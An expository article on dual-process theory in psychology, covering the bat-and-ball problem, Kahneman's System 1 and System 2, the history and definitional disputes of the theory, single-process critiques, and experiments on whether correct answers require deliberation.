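# Dual-process theory: fast and slow thinking, and feelings as quick classifiers of situations

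## Two kinds of thinking: the idea and where it came from

Dual-process theory is a family of views in psychology that divide human thinking into two kinds. One is fast, automatic and often emotional, and the other is slow and effortful. Psychologists use the theory to explain, for example, why people often get problems wrong that they are able to solve. The standard illustration is an arithmetic problem. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The price of the bat is one dollar higher than the price of the ball. What is the price of the ball?

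Almost everyone thinks first of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost a dollar more, or $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If *b* is the price of the ball in dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1, so *b* + (*b* + 1) = 1.10, which gives 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

The algebra is easy, yet about half of the students who tried the puzzle at two good universities got it wrong. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002), the published form of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, gives Shane Frederick's counts of wrong answers as 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at Michigan. Kahneman's explanation is that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and ten cents is about the right size for an answer. He also concluded that these students had not checked their answers, but the counts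 alone can't establish that, since a person may check an answer and still get it wrong. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) made the puzzle part of a three-question test of how well people "resist reporting the first response that comes to mind".

The thought "10 cents" is an example of System 1 thinking, also called Type 1 thinking or intuition, which runs by itself once triggered, places little demand on working memory and is usually fast. Doing the algebra is System 2 thinking, also called Type 2 thinking or deliberation, which uses working memory, takes effort and is usually slow. Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information at one time, such as the numbers needed to split a restaurant bill without paper. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on this store. Overtaking a truck on a narrow road puts a high load on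 the driver, so passengers may stop talking until the driver has passed it.

Psychologists can also use mental load to tell the two kinds of thinking apart, because effortful tasks interfere with each other, while an effortless task is hardly affected by doing another at the same time. Most adults can answer 2 + 2 while turning left into traffic, but working out 17 × 24 during the turn would be dangerous. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, a revision of the lecture for economists, treats this difference in effort as the most useful sign of which kind of thinking a person is doing. He thought it safe to predict that more people would fail the bat-and-ball problem if they had to remember a list of words while solving it.

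### A much-rediscovered distinction

Evans, in *Dual process theories*, finds the idea of two kinds of thinking in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud, and argues that none of the late twentieth-century authors who presented it as new originated it. Histories of the subject commonly start with William James, but Raekstad, in *The philosophical pre-history of the duplex mind*, argues that David Hume had a complete theory of this type more than 150 years before James.

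James's version is still useful because it distinguishes the two kinds of thinking by what they can reach rather than by their speed. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he wrote that much of our thinking consists of "trains of images suggested one by another", a kind of reverie that he supposed the higher animals were capable of too. This kind of thinking can only bring back what experience has already joined together. In reasoning proper, the thinker picks out an abstract feature of a thing and follows it to a conclusion they may never have met before. A slow daydream would therefore count as the same kind of thinking as a snap association.

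The experiments that led to the present theory began with a proposal about how people solve logical puzzles. In 1975 Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed that people reach their answers by one process and explain them by another, so that the explanation is a rationalisation and gives no insight into how they reached the answer. In a test of this proposal, separate groups of people were told that different solutions to a puzzle were correct, and had to justify them. They tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons. In an interview, Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024), Evans separates early theories like this one, in which people use slow thinking to justify an intuitive answer, from later ones, in which they can use it to replace a wrong intuitive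 answer with a reasoned one. The bat-and-ball problem, as psychologists usually describe it, fits the later theories. Evans believes that a single framework can include both kinds of theory.

Seymour Epstein came to the distinction through the study of personality and a disagreement with Freud. Freud had divided the mind into a primary process, which works by wish and association and produces dreams, and a more realistic secondary process. Epstein (1994), in *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, objected that an animal running on the primary process alone would starve while hallucinating food, so it is hard to see how that process could have evolved as the foundation of mental life. He replaced it with an "experiential system", which learns from what happens to a person and mostly serves that person well, and which operates alongside a "rational system" that uses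 logic and evidence. The two can disagree, as when people who are afraid of flying know that driving is more dangerous but still drive long distances because they feel safer on the road.

By then the same contrast had many names, partly because researchers in different fields often drew it without knowing of each other's work, as Evans and Stanovich (2013) point out. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, lists fourteen rows of labels, including automatic and controlled, heuristic and systematic, and impulsive and reflective. He also warns readers not to infer from these columns that there are just two systems, and the definition is still disputed. Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed "System 1" and "System 2" as neutral terms. Kahneman used them in his 2002 Nobel lecture and brought them to a general audience in *Thinking, Fast and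 Slow* (2011), which had sold more than a million copies by 2012.

### Kahneman's account

When most people now speak of fast and slow thinking, they have in mind Kahneman's account, which grew out of his work with Amos Tversky on errors of judgement. *Of 2 Minds*, *Scientific American*'s reprint of the first chapter of his 2011 book, presents the two systems as characters in a story. System 1 is always running and supplies impressions, intuitions and impulses. System 2 normally makes little effort and mostly accepts them. Impressions that a person endorses become beliefs, and endorsed impulses become voluntary actions. System 2 works harder when no answer comes to mind, as with 17 × 24, when something surprising happens, or when a person notices that they are about to make a mistake, such as blurting out an insult.

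In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman uses the word "judgment" only for something explicit and intentional, so he counts System 2 as involved in every judgment, even if it only accepts an impression. A wrong intuitive answer therefore always involves both systems. The student who writes "10 cents" has had a misleading impression and has also failed to correct it. Correcting the answer need not remove the impression. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the fins at their ends. Someone who has measured them knows they are equal and will say so, but one still looks longer.

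System 1 can be skilled. A chess master who walks past a board and announces mate in three is thinking intuitively by Kahneman's criteria, and so is an experienced nurse who notices the early signs of heart failure. Stanovich says in his interview with Social Science Space that a person can practise a sound rule until it becomes automatic, so it is a mistake to assume that errors must be fast and correct answers slow.

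Kahneman was nonetheless interested in the errors, which he explained in terms of heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a simple rule for reaching a judgement from part of the available information. For example, a tourist might pick the restaurant with the longest queue. A bias is an error that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. The tourist's rule produces a bias because it overrates restaurants where the service is slow. In the 1970s Kahneman and Tversky described several heuristics separately. Kahneman and Frederick later proposed a mechanism common to them, which they called attribute substitution. A person tries to judge one property of a thing (the target attribute), finds it hard to assess, and relies on another property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute), often without noticing the substitution.

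Three studies that Kahneman describes in the 2003 revision are relevant here, though they are not equally strong. In one, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with their lives in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was close to zero (0.12) when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman thinks the dating question called up a feeling about the students' love lives, which they then reported when asked about happiness. He admits that this is an inference. The correlations show that the order of the questions matters a good deal, but a student who had just thought about romance might have deliberately decided that it was relevant to happiness.

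The second study tests the substitution more directly. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, rather dull in his writing, fond of corny puns and not much interested in other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the same fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A third group, which did not see the sketch, estimated how many students each field had. The psychology students were told that the sketch was based on personality tests of doubtful validity, so they had good reason to give it little weight and favor the large fields. Yet their average likelihood rankings correlated at 0.98 with the resemblance rankings and at −0.63 with the estimated sizes of the fields. The second correlation is negative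 because Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields. Different people ranked likelihood and resemblance, so the 0.98 correlation can't be due to participants trying to be consistent. It is hard to explain unless the people asked to judge probability were in effect judging resemblance.

The third problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. When people ranked descriptions of her present life by probability, 89 percent put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But some of them may have taken plain "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their ranking reasonable, so the Tom W. problem is better evidence.

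One chapter of the 2011 book relies on priming experiments, in which a word or picture is supposed to alter people's behaviour without their noticing. Many priming findings proved hard to repeat, and Kahneman conceded that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants. The results on Tom W. and the bat and ball do not depend on the priming experiments.

Kahneman called the two systems "fictitious characters", and neither is located in a particular part of the brain. He used them because people follow a sentence about an agent more easily than one about an abstract process. He knew that colleagues disapproved, since a little person inside the head explains nothing, but he meant each such sentence as shorthand for a plainer claim. In the 2003 paper, for instance, "System 2 monitors the activities of System 1" stands for a hypothesis about what would happen if something disrupted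 a person's effortful thinking, which an experimenter can test by adding cognitive load. Others have meant the division more literally. Evans, in *In two minds*, wrote of theories that in essence posit "two minds in one brain", though he has since given up the idea of a single System 2 in favour of several, which have in common only that they engage working memory.

### Fast and emotional

When people face a hard question, they may instead answer an easier one about how they feel. In his talk *Two Systems in the Mind*, Kahneman (2012) describes a study from a time of terrorist attacks in Europe. Some people said how much they would pay for insurance that paid out $100,000 on death for any reason, and others said how much they would pay for a policy that covered only death in a terrorist incident. The second group offered much more, even though the first policy also covers death in a terrorist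 incident. Kahneman says that people find it hard to work out what a policy is worth but know how afraid they are.

Fear of this kind involves affect, a feeling of goodness or badness attached to a thing or situation, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Examples are the small lift at seeing a friend's name on the phone and the slight recoil from a carton of milk that might be off. Dual-process theorists have differed over how much affect matters. Evans's 2008 review lists twenty-two pairs of attributes that authors have ascribed to the two systems, but leaves out emotion. Evans treats the subject as outside the review's scope, saying only that emotion would clearly belong in the System 1 column. Epstein considers it central, holding that the experiential system is guided by pleasure and pain, and by the "vibes" left by past experience. Kahneman moved toward Epstein's view. The Nobel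 lecture describes the operations of System 1 as fast, automatic, effortless and associative, and the revision a year later adds "often emotionally charged". In the 2011 talk, Kahneman said that System 1 generates emotions.

The claim that the first kind of thinking is fast is separate from the claim that it is emotional, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The 2003 revision describes an experiment of John Bargh's in which people cleared words from a screen with a lever, half of them by pulling it towards themselves and half by pushing it away. Although the meaning of the words was irrelevant to the task, people were relatively quicker to pull for pleasant words such as LOVE and to push for unpleasant ones such as VOMIT. If the result is sound, people can tell good from bad within a fraction of a second. That doesn't show that everything people do so quickly involves feeling,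 and knowing that 2 + 2 = 4 seems to involve none. Feelings also aren't always brief. Dread of an operation can last for weeks and keep a person deliberating the whole time.

Epstein also argues that emotions cannot judge anything by themselves, so an interpretation of events must come before them, usually too fast for the person to be aware of it. Psychologists call this appraisal. A person evaluates what an event means for their goals and safety, and that evaluation gives rise to an emotion. A man who is shoved on a railway platform will be angry if he takes the shove for rudeness, and frightened if he takes it for an attack. Appraisal closely resembles the work of a classifier, which is any process that uses some features of an input to assign it to a category, as an email program uses the sender and a few words to identify junk mail. Anger and fear would then come from sorting the shove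 into different categories, and each would prepare the man for something different.

This history raises three questions. The first is whether there are two kinds of thinking, one kind that varies by degree, or many kinds under two labels. The second is whether feelings mostly distort judgement, as in the insurance study, or let people recognise quickly and with little effort what sort of situation they are in. The third, a practical one, is whether learning systems, both brains and machines, should follow the same design, since they take in far more than they can examine carefully. That design would react quickly and roughly to everything and work slowly on the little that seems to need it.

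## What makes thinking fast or slow in kind

Running differs in kind from walking because only a runner has both feet off the ground for part of every stride. Speed doesn't separate the two, since a fast walker can overtake a slow jogger. Dual-process theorists need a similar feature to distinguish fast thinking from slow thinking. Without one, the two may be a single activity that people do at different speeds, which is roughly what single-process theorists believe.

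### The feature lists

For a long time theorists offered many features at once. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, list the ones that authors have most often attributed to the two kinds of thinking. These are some of the pairs:

| System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|
| Fast | Slow |
| Unconscious | Conscious |
| Automatic | Controlled |
| Associative | Rule-based |
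| Many operations at once | One operation at a time |
| Tied to a context | Abstract |
| Biased answers | Correct answers |
| Unrelated to cognitive ability | Related to cognitive ability |

Associative thinking is close to James's trains of images, while rule-based thinking applies a general rule, such as a rule of algebra, to a particular case.

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that the features in each column of such a table do not always occur together, so a fast thought need not also be unconscious, automatic and probably wrong. Two years later, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer expressed the objection in numbers. Six either-or features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but if the columns describe two systems, only two of those combinations should occur.

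*The Mythical Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018) focuses on four features of a mental process: whether it is conscious, intentional (started by a goal), controllable (the person can stop or change it) and efficient (it takes little mental effort). On the usual view, System 2 thinking is conscious, intentional, controllable and inefficient, and System 1 thinking is the opposite on all four counts. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay, describes several of the paper's counterexamples to this view. Skilled typists pay no attention to individual keystrokes, but they never start typing without meaning to write something. An experienced driver who turns into their own street intends to do so, but the turn takes almost no effort and the driver may not remember it afterwards.

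The bat-and-ball problem is another mixed case. People can't help thinking of 10 cents, and no experimenter has found a way to make them think first of 8 or 13 cents. But the thought comes only to someone trying to solve the problem, so it is intentional as well as uncontrollable. The same is true of Kahneman and Tversky's famous question about whether more English words begin with K or have K as their third letter. Most people wrongly say that more begin with K, because those words come to mind more easily. They would not have called up any such words if nobody had asked. Melnikoff and Bargh find it ironic that psychologists often cite this research in support of the two columns.

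These cases refute the claim that the four features always go together. Melnikoff and Bargh also believe that the features are not correlated at all, a stronger claim that mixed cases can't establish. Some tall people are light, but height and weight are still correlated. To test the stronger claim, someone would have to measure all four features across a fair sample of mental processes, and it is hard to see how to draw such a sample. Melnikoff and Bargh's claim that nobody had shown the correlation to exist is better supported.

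### Two defining features

Evans and Stanovich accept that the features in each column do not always occur together. Each had said so before most of the critics did, and they think the 64-cell argument attacks a theory that nobody holds. In their view, a dual-process theory needs only one defining feature, which every process of one kind has and every process of the other kind lacks. The other features can be correlates, which often accompany it but need not.

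The defining feature of System 1 is autonomy. An autonomous process must run when its trigger appears, and it doesn't depend on continuing control from elsewhere in the mind. A literate adult who looks at a billboard, for example, can't help reading the words. Evans and Stanovich define System 2 by combining the features each had emphasised before. Evans had emphasised the use of working memory, and Stanovich had emphasised what he calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from what one believes. If you wonder whether a stone would knock an apple out of a tree, you can picture the apple falling without believing that it has fallen. Keeping the imagined apple separate from the real one takes working memory, so Evans and Stanovich think the two definitions fit together.

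The definition explains why some of the other features are common. Working memory is small, so thinking that relies on it tends to be slow and go one step at a time. People who can hold more in working memory tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so success at System 2 tasks should correlate with intelligence. System 2 thinking is less closely tied to correct answers, since intuitions can be skilled and people can put great effort into applying the wrong rule. Evans and Stanovich expect effort to help mainly when a problem is new to people and they are motivated to get it right.

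Under this definition, System 2 is a fairly unified category, but System 1 includes instincts, conditioned reactions, practised skills and some of the ways people regulate their emotions, which may have little in common except that they run by themselves. Stanovich has renamed it "the autonomous set of systems" for this reason, and both he and Evans have replaced "System 1" and "System 2" with "Type 1" and "Type 2", which don't suggest two mechanisms. The category is a little like "invertebrate", which includes both squid and wasps because neither has a backbone. The word is accurate, but a biologist can't predict much about an animal from it. Mugg (2016), in *The dual-process turn*, argues that the retreat to defining features fails to save the theory, partly because the new versions are so broad.

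Pennycook and colleagues (2018), including Evans and Stanovich, replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy and did not require the other features to occur together. In their 2018 rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a theory has to make predictions, and a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields none. They also quoted passages in which the people who had signed the reply continued to describe System 1 as fast, effortless and unconscious.

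The rejoinder succeeds against the claim that no correlation is needed, but it is weaker against the 2013 paper, where Evans and Stanovich predict correlations and name conditions under which they should disappear. For example, only about one person in ten solves the abstract form of a certain four-card logic puzzle, and those who do tend to be more intelligent. When the puzzle concerns certain familiar situations, many more people solve it, and the link with intelligence largely disappears. Evans and Stanovich explain this by saying that familiar cues let people reach the answer by System 1. Their definition therefore has consequences, since it helps explain this result.

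### Hard cases

When Kahneman's chess master sees a mate at a glance, the process belongs to System 1, despite the years of study behind it, because the position triggers the thought and the master needn't hold anything in working memory. A weaker player might find the same mate by imagining each move and reply, which is System 2. The definition classifies thinking by its process rather than its answer, so nobody can tell from the move alone which kind of thinking produced it.

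Mental arithmetic is harder to classify. A small child works out 2 + 2 by counting, which fills working memory, while an adult knows the answer. The definition classifies both cases correctly. But for months in between, the child counts more quickly, skips steps, and sometimes remembers the answer. Each attempt may be either counting or remembering, with remembering becoming more common, in which case there are two kinds of thinking throughout the child's learning. Or the counting itself may need less and less working memory until it needs almost none, in which case it doesn't change kind on any particular day. Evans and Stanovich count skills as System 1 once a person has practised them "to the point of automaticity", but they do not say how to locate that point.

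Daydreaming has a defining feature of each system. Someone who daydreams about resigning in front of the whole office does not believe that they have resigned, so they are keeping a supposition separate from belief, which is supposed to be the mark of System 2. But people can daydream without intending to, and the scenes often follow one another without any effort at control, so by the test of autonomy daydreaming is System 1. One could reply that System 2 requires a person to sustain and steer the supposition for some purpose, which would include planning a resignation speech but exclude drifting through the scene. That seems a reasonable repair, but it makes control the deciding feature, and Evans and Stanovich moved control to the list of correlates.

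Autonomy is also a problematic criterion if it means that a process must run whenever its trigger appears. By that standard, "10 cents" is not the product of an autonomous process, because people who read the problem without trying to solve it don't think of 10 cents. Psychologists used to regard automatic processes as immune to a person's goals and attention. *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing*, a paper on words and images shown too briefly for people to notice, points out that attention and task demands often alter supposedly automatic effects, so few processes meet the old standard. It is more plausible to call a process autonomous if it runs to its end without further control once the person's goals and attention are in place. The answer "10 cents" meets this weaker standard, and so does the driver's turn into their own street.

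### The case for a single process

Critics who think there is only one kind of thinking do not deny that people sometimes answer at once and sometimes work hard. They deny that the difference is one of kind. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's version of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. All judgements, whether intuitive or deliberate, come from applying rules of the form "if these cues are present, conclude this".
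2. The same rule can lie behind an intuitive judgement and a deliberate one.
3. What does vary, such as how difficult a rule is to apply and how much attention a person can spare for it, varies by degree.
4. If one process with varying quantities explains people's judgements, there is no reason to assume two.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose two tourists follow the same rule and pick the restaurant with the longest queue. One drifts towards the queue without thinking about it, while the other reasons explicitly that local people know where to eat and that a queue shows where they go.

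Evans and Stanovich accept the first premise but think it proves nothing. A computer can simulate any associative process, so in that sense the process follows rules, as a thermostat does. But knowing that a thermostat and a judge both follow rules doesn't tell us whether they work in the same way. Evans and Stanovich reply to the third premise that differences of degree exist within System 2. A person can check a bill with more or less care, but uses working memory either way. They call these differences "modes" of thinking and say that critics have mistaken them for the difference between types. This reply shows that a continuum of effort is compatible with two types, but the critics could accept that and still ask for evidence of a gap between the types.

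Both sides of the dispute over the fourth premise use the same example as evidence. In experiments that Evans ran with Julie Barston and Paul Pollard in 1983, people judged whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71 percent accepted it. Another argument had the same form but concluded that some millionaires are not rich people, and only 10 percent accepted that. When the conclusion did follow, 89 percent accepted it if it was believable and 56 percent if it was not. So both logic and belief affect people's answers. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer say that this is a conflict between two rules and does not justify inferring two kinds of process.

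Evans and Stanovich agree that the conflict between logic and belief does not by itself show two processes. They put more weight on the finding that people become less logical and rely more on belief when they have to answer quickly or remember something else at the same time. If these demands only made the task harder, one would expect more guessing, and the effects of logic and belief would both shrink. Evans and Stanovich also cite brain-imaging studies in which different regions are active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. They add that people who get such a problem right can usually explain how, while nobody explains a wrong answer by saying that they went by believability.

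Evans and Stanovich anticipate how a single-process theorist would answer this. "Accept what is believable" may be an easy rule and "check whether it follows" a hard one. People under time pressure or load would then fall back on the easy rule, and their answers would depend less on logic and more on belief, as the experiments found. Evans and Stanovich reply that there is too much other evidence of qualitative differences for this to be plausible. But brain imaging doesn't decide the question either, since two rules that use different information might well engage different regions. The load experiments do establish that one of the two ways of answering needs much more working memory than the other. Both sides can accept that and still disagree about whether a large difference in working memory is a difference in kind.

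In 2013, Kruglanski argued that Evans and Stanovich's own theory fits a single-process view. In their default-interventionist model, intuition answers first and deliberation only sometimes intervenes. A single-process theorist can describe the same events as one process that starts with little effort and may later use more. If autonomy and controlled attention are opposite ends of one scale, as Kruglanski and other critics maintain, then the model describes movement along that scale. Both theories predict the same order of events, a quick answer and then perhaps a better one.

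Rachel Stephens, John Dunn and Brett Hayes tried to settle the matter with state-trace analysis, a family of statistical methods. Suppose people rate arguments in two ways, by whether the conclusion is plausible and by whether it necessarily follows. If both ratings depend on a single quantity, the perceived strength of the argument, a change that raises one rating should never lower the other. On a graph of one rating against the other, the points would lie on a single rising curve. If the ratings depend on two quantities, some changes should push them in opposite directions, and the points will scatter off the curve. In 2018 they applied an extension of this method to a large set of experiments, and the model that survived had one dimension of argument strength, with a separate threshold for each kind of rating. In that model, people need a stronger argument to say that a conclusion necessarily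 follows than to say that it is plausible.

That is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks that judgements of plausibility come from System 1 and judgements of logical necessity from System 2. It is less of a difficulty for dual-process theory as a whole, because someone can judge plausibility slowly or necessity quickly. A single dimension also does not imply a single process, just as the level of water in a bath is one number however many taps are running. Dunn and colleagues (2023) nevertheless see little justification for keeping the distinction between intuition and deliberation, and propose to treat reasoning as a kind of decision in which people weigh several cues.

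### Whether the dispute can be settled

De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, recommends that psychologists drop the thirty-year debate over whether fast and slow thinking differ in kind or only in degree. He argues that no good evidence now settles it, and that settling it would make no difference to psychologists. Dual-process theorists often say that a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind when it is large enough, but he argues that no amount of data can show how large that is. Settling the debate would also not help anyone predict anything new about how intuition and deliberation work or interact. Psychologists can study when people stop to think, and what they gain by it, under either theory. De Neys considers it more urgent to drop exclusivity, the assumption that some answers can come only from deliberation, and he makes that the centre of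 his case in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*.

In *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, the philosopher Aliya Dewey argues that De Neys gives up too soon. Sciences generalise by sorting things into types, so it ought to matter whether intuition and deliberation belong to one type or two. Dewey agrees that nobody can settle the debate by comparing properties that lie on a scale, such as effort, but she proposes comparing algorithms instead, the step-by-step procedures that thinking carries out. Psychologists were already familiar with this way of dividing up a problem. In *Two of What?*, Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014) distinguish research on which inputs lead to which outputs from research at the algorithmic level, and most experiments on reasoning observe only inputs and outputs.

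Dewey suggests that dual-process theorists commit themselves to a claim about what happens when a person starts to deliberate. When the mind detects a conflict, it brings in extra resources, and she proposes that it does so all at once, like a light switch turning on a lamp. System 1 processes would then be those that run before the switch, and System 2 processes those that run after it. The procedures on either side would also have to differ in some interesting way, since one can draw a dividing line anywhere. They might differ in how much of the mind's resources they use. Before the switch, people might use only procedures that need few resources, some of which are poor, like the substitution in the bat-and-ball problem, and some of which are very good. After it, they might use procedures that need many, which can also be good or poor.

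Critics could refute this version of the theory by showing either that resources come in gradually or that the procedures before and after the switch are not interestingly different. Dewey accepts that this makes the critics' task easier, since they need to refute only one of two bold claims, but she thinks the burden of proof belongs with the dual-process theorists because they are adding types. She also admits that her proposal, as De Neys pointed out to her, defines the two kinds in theory but gives no way to tell in an experiment which kind is occurring. She suspects that telling them apart will require evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour. De Neys replied in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models Debate*.

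### What a precise model looks like

One study shows what it takes to compare algorithms. Sarah Forst and Andreas Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people each make 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, participants saw whether each of four experts expected each stock to do well, and how often each expert had been right. They told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to decide consciously and take their time.

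In one of the choices, the experts had been right 94, 79, 73 and 63 percent of the time. The best expert liked both stocks, the second-best liked only stock B, and the other two liked only stock A. A person who follows the most accurate expert who prefers one stock to the other will choose B. A person who counts favourable opinions will choose A, by three to two. A third procedure weights each expert by how far their accuracy exceeds 50 percent, and it also favours A, because 0.23 + 0.13 = 0.36 is more than 0.29. A person could carry out any of these procedures step by step in working memory.

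The fourth candidate was a network model that Glöckner had developed with Tilmann Betsch. It represents each expert and each stock as a point with a level of activation. An expert's point raises the activation of stocks the expert likes and lowers that of stocks the expert dislikes. The influence also runs the other way, so a stock whose activation is rising raises the activation of the experts who favour it. All the points adjust together in repeated rounds until the network settles, and the stock with the higher activation is the choice. The size of its lead predicts how confident the person will be, and the number of rounds predicts how long the decision will take. The models can therefore be told apart by decision time even when they predict the same choice. A step-by-step procedure takes longer the more information it uses, while the network can settle faster with extra information if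 the information is consistent.

The instructions changed how long people took to decide and how conscious their decisions felt, but people who deliberated showed no sign of switching to step-by-step procedures. The network model fitted most participants best in both groups, and it predicted decision times and confidence better for those who deliberated than for those who went by intuition. Deliberation did bring choices closer to those that probability theory recommends.

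This is good evidence that people can take their time, feel that they are deliberating, and still use the same procedure as before. It is weaker evidence against two kinds of thinking. All the information was on the screen and nobody had to reason hypothetically, so the slower group may have done little System 2 thinking by Evans and Stanovich's definition. It would be surprising if people worked out 17 × 24 by letting a network settle. In the model, deliberation also has the separate role of checking the information that goes into the network and correcting it if necessary, and a dual-process theorist might ask what kind of process does that. Still, Forst and Glöckner's models predict which choice a person will make, how long it will take and how sure the person will be, and the data could have contradicted any of these predictions. Defining System 2 as thinking that uses working memory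 yields no such predictions, so a testable definition would also have to specify a procedure that does.

### System 2 as a series of System 1 steps

The two sides may both be partly right, if System 2 consists of System 1 processes arranged in a certain way. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* argues for this view using the example of 17 × 24. Most people can't see the answer immediately, but they can see that 10 × 24 is 240. They remember that number, work out that 7 × 24 is 168, perhaps by adding 140 and 28, and add the two results to get 408. Each step comes to mind more or less by itself, as 2 + 2 = 4 does. The effort is in keeping the original problem and the partial results in working memory, and in using the right one in the next step.

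The essay tries to break down ten of Kahneman's examples of System 2 activities in this way. To count the letter *a* on a page, for instance, a person keeps their attention on the text, recognises each *a* automatically, and adds one to a number held in working memory. Some philosophers go further and call System 2 a virtual system. A computer can run a program that makes it behave like a different machine without new hardware. These philosophers suggest that people similarly get a slow reasoner out of their fast processes by talking to themselves, picturing things and writing things down.

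This view explains why deliberation is slow and why it competes with other tasks for working memory. It also explains why people can often report how they reached an answer, since the partial results were in their minds as they went along. It accounts for the effect of practice, because a series of steps repeated often enough can become a single step. And it doesn't require a little person inside the head who decides what to think about next, because the choice of the next step can itself be automatic. Evans, whom the essay quotes, similarly compares the systems behind deliberation to "ad hoc committees" that form to deal with one problem and then break up, and he thinks that some fast, unconscious process must put the committee together.

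The view has less evidence behind it than its appeal suggests. The breakdowns in the essay come from introspection, and with a little ingenuity one could probably describe any mental activity as a series of simpler ones. Arithmetic suits the view unusually well because people learn it at school as a series of steps. But if the view is correct, whether fast and slow thinking use different components is a separate question from whether they organise the same components differently. The answer could be no to the first and yes to the second, just as walking and running are different gaits that use the same legs.

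### What deliberation does

De Neys (2025), in *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, says that deliberation serves several purposes, including response control, response generation, response justification and regulation. Most of the argument so far has treated deliberation as a single activity aimed at finding a better answer than the intuitive one.

In the bat-and-ball problem, a student who thinks of 10 cents but stops before writing it down is controlling a response. A student who does the algebra and gets 5 cents is generating one. If a friend then asks why the answer is 5, the student has to justify it, and may need to deliberate to do so even if the answer came immediately. Regulation is managing one's own thinking. It resembles what Stanovich calls the reflective mind, the level at which a person's goals and habits of thought determine whether they will question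 an intuition. He distinguishes this from the ability to correct the intuition, on the grounds that intelligence tests measure that ability but not the inclination to use it.

These functions can occur separately. A student may hold back the answer "10 cents" and then fail to find a better one, or may give reasons for an answer without ever having doubted it, as Wason and Evans's participants did. The time people spend on a problem is therefore a poor guide to how they are deliberating. A student who thinks for a full minute and then writes "10 cents" may have spent that minute justifying the answer.

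## What experiments show about intuition and deliberation

Many experiments on reasoning study one function of deliberation, which is generating answers that intuition supposedly cannot. The usual account of the bat-and-ball problem, for example, holds that only deliberation can produce the answer 5 cents. This assumption, called exclusivity, does not follow from there being two kinds of thinking, since people might often reach the same answer by either.

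The exclusivity assumption applies only to problems in which an appealing quick answer conflicts with a rule of logic or probability. Nobody doubts that an adult can halve $100 without deliberating. De Neys finds the same assumption in theories of morality and cooperation. Some psychologists think people are selfish by intuition and need deliberation to be generous, and others think the reverse, but both groups assume that one of the two choices requires deliberation.

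If exclusivity is true, correct answers to such problems should take longer than wrong ones. They should also be more common among people with larger working memories, and less common when people have to hurry or remember something else. If people always start with an intuitive answer, as in the default-interventionist model, those who end up right should usually have been wrong at first.

### Early support

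The early evidence fitted the first three predictions. In 2005 Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes studied belief bias, the tendency to accept a conclusion because it is believable, as most people did with the argument about cigarettes. They had people judge arguments of this type either within ten seconds or with no time limit. Those who had to hurry relied more on belief and got fewer answers right, and both differences were substantial. A year later De Neys reported that people took much longer to give correct answers to several classic problems than to give wrong ones. Other studies found that people who scored well on tests of cognitive ability gave more correct answers.

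None of this shows how people who got a problem right reached their answer. Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?* that they may have started deliberating straight away and never considered the wrong answer. The fourth prediction therefore had little evidence behind it. Frederick had reported, based on what people said and scribbled in the margins, that those who solved the problems on his test often thought of the wrong answer first, but he did not say how many did.

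The early studies also could have tested exclusivity more severely. Almost any theory predicts that people reason worse in a hurry, but exclusivity predicts that without deliberation they should get no correct answers except by lucky guesses. How much accuracy falls under time pressure therefore matters more than whether it falls.

### How much time pressure matters

*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) gives a good estimate of how much constraints on people's thinking reduce their accuracy on reasoning problems. In a preregistered experiment, 1,706 participants worked on problems covering six well-known biases, including the one in the Linda problem. According to De Neys, the constraints lowered average accuracy from about 62 to 52 percent. This is a meaningful drop, but people still gave more than four-fifths as many correct answers as they did without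 the constraints.

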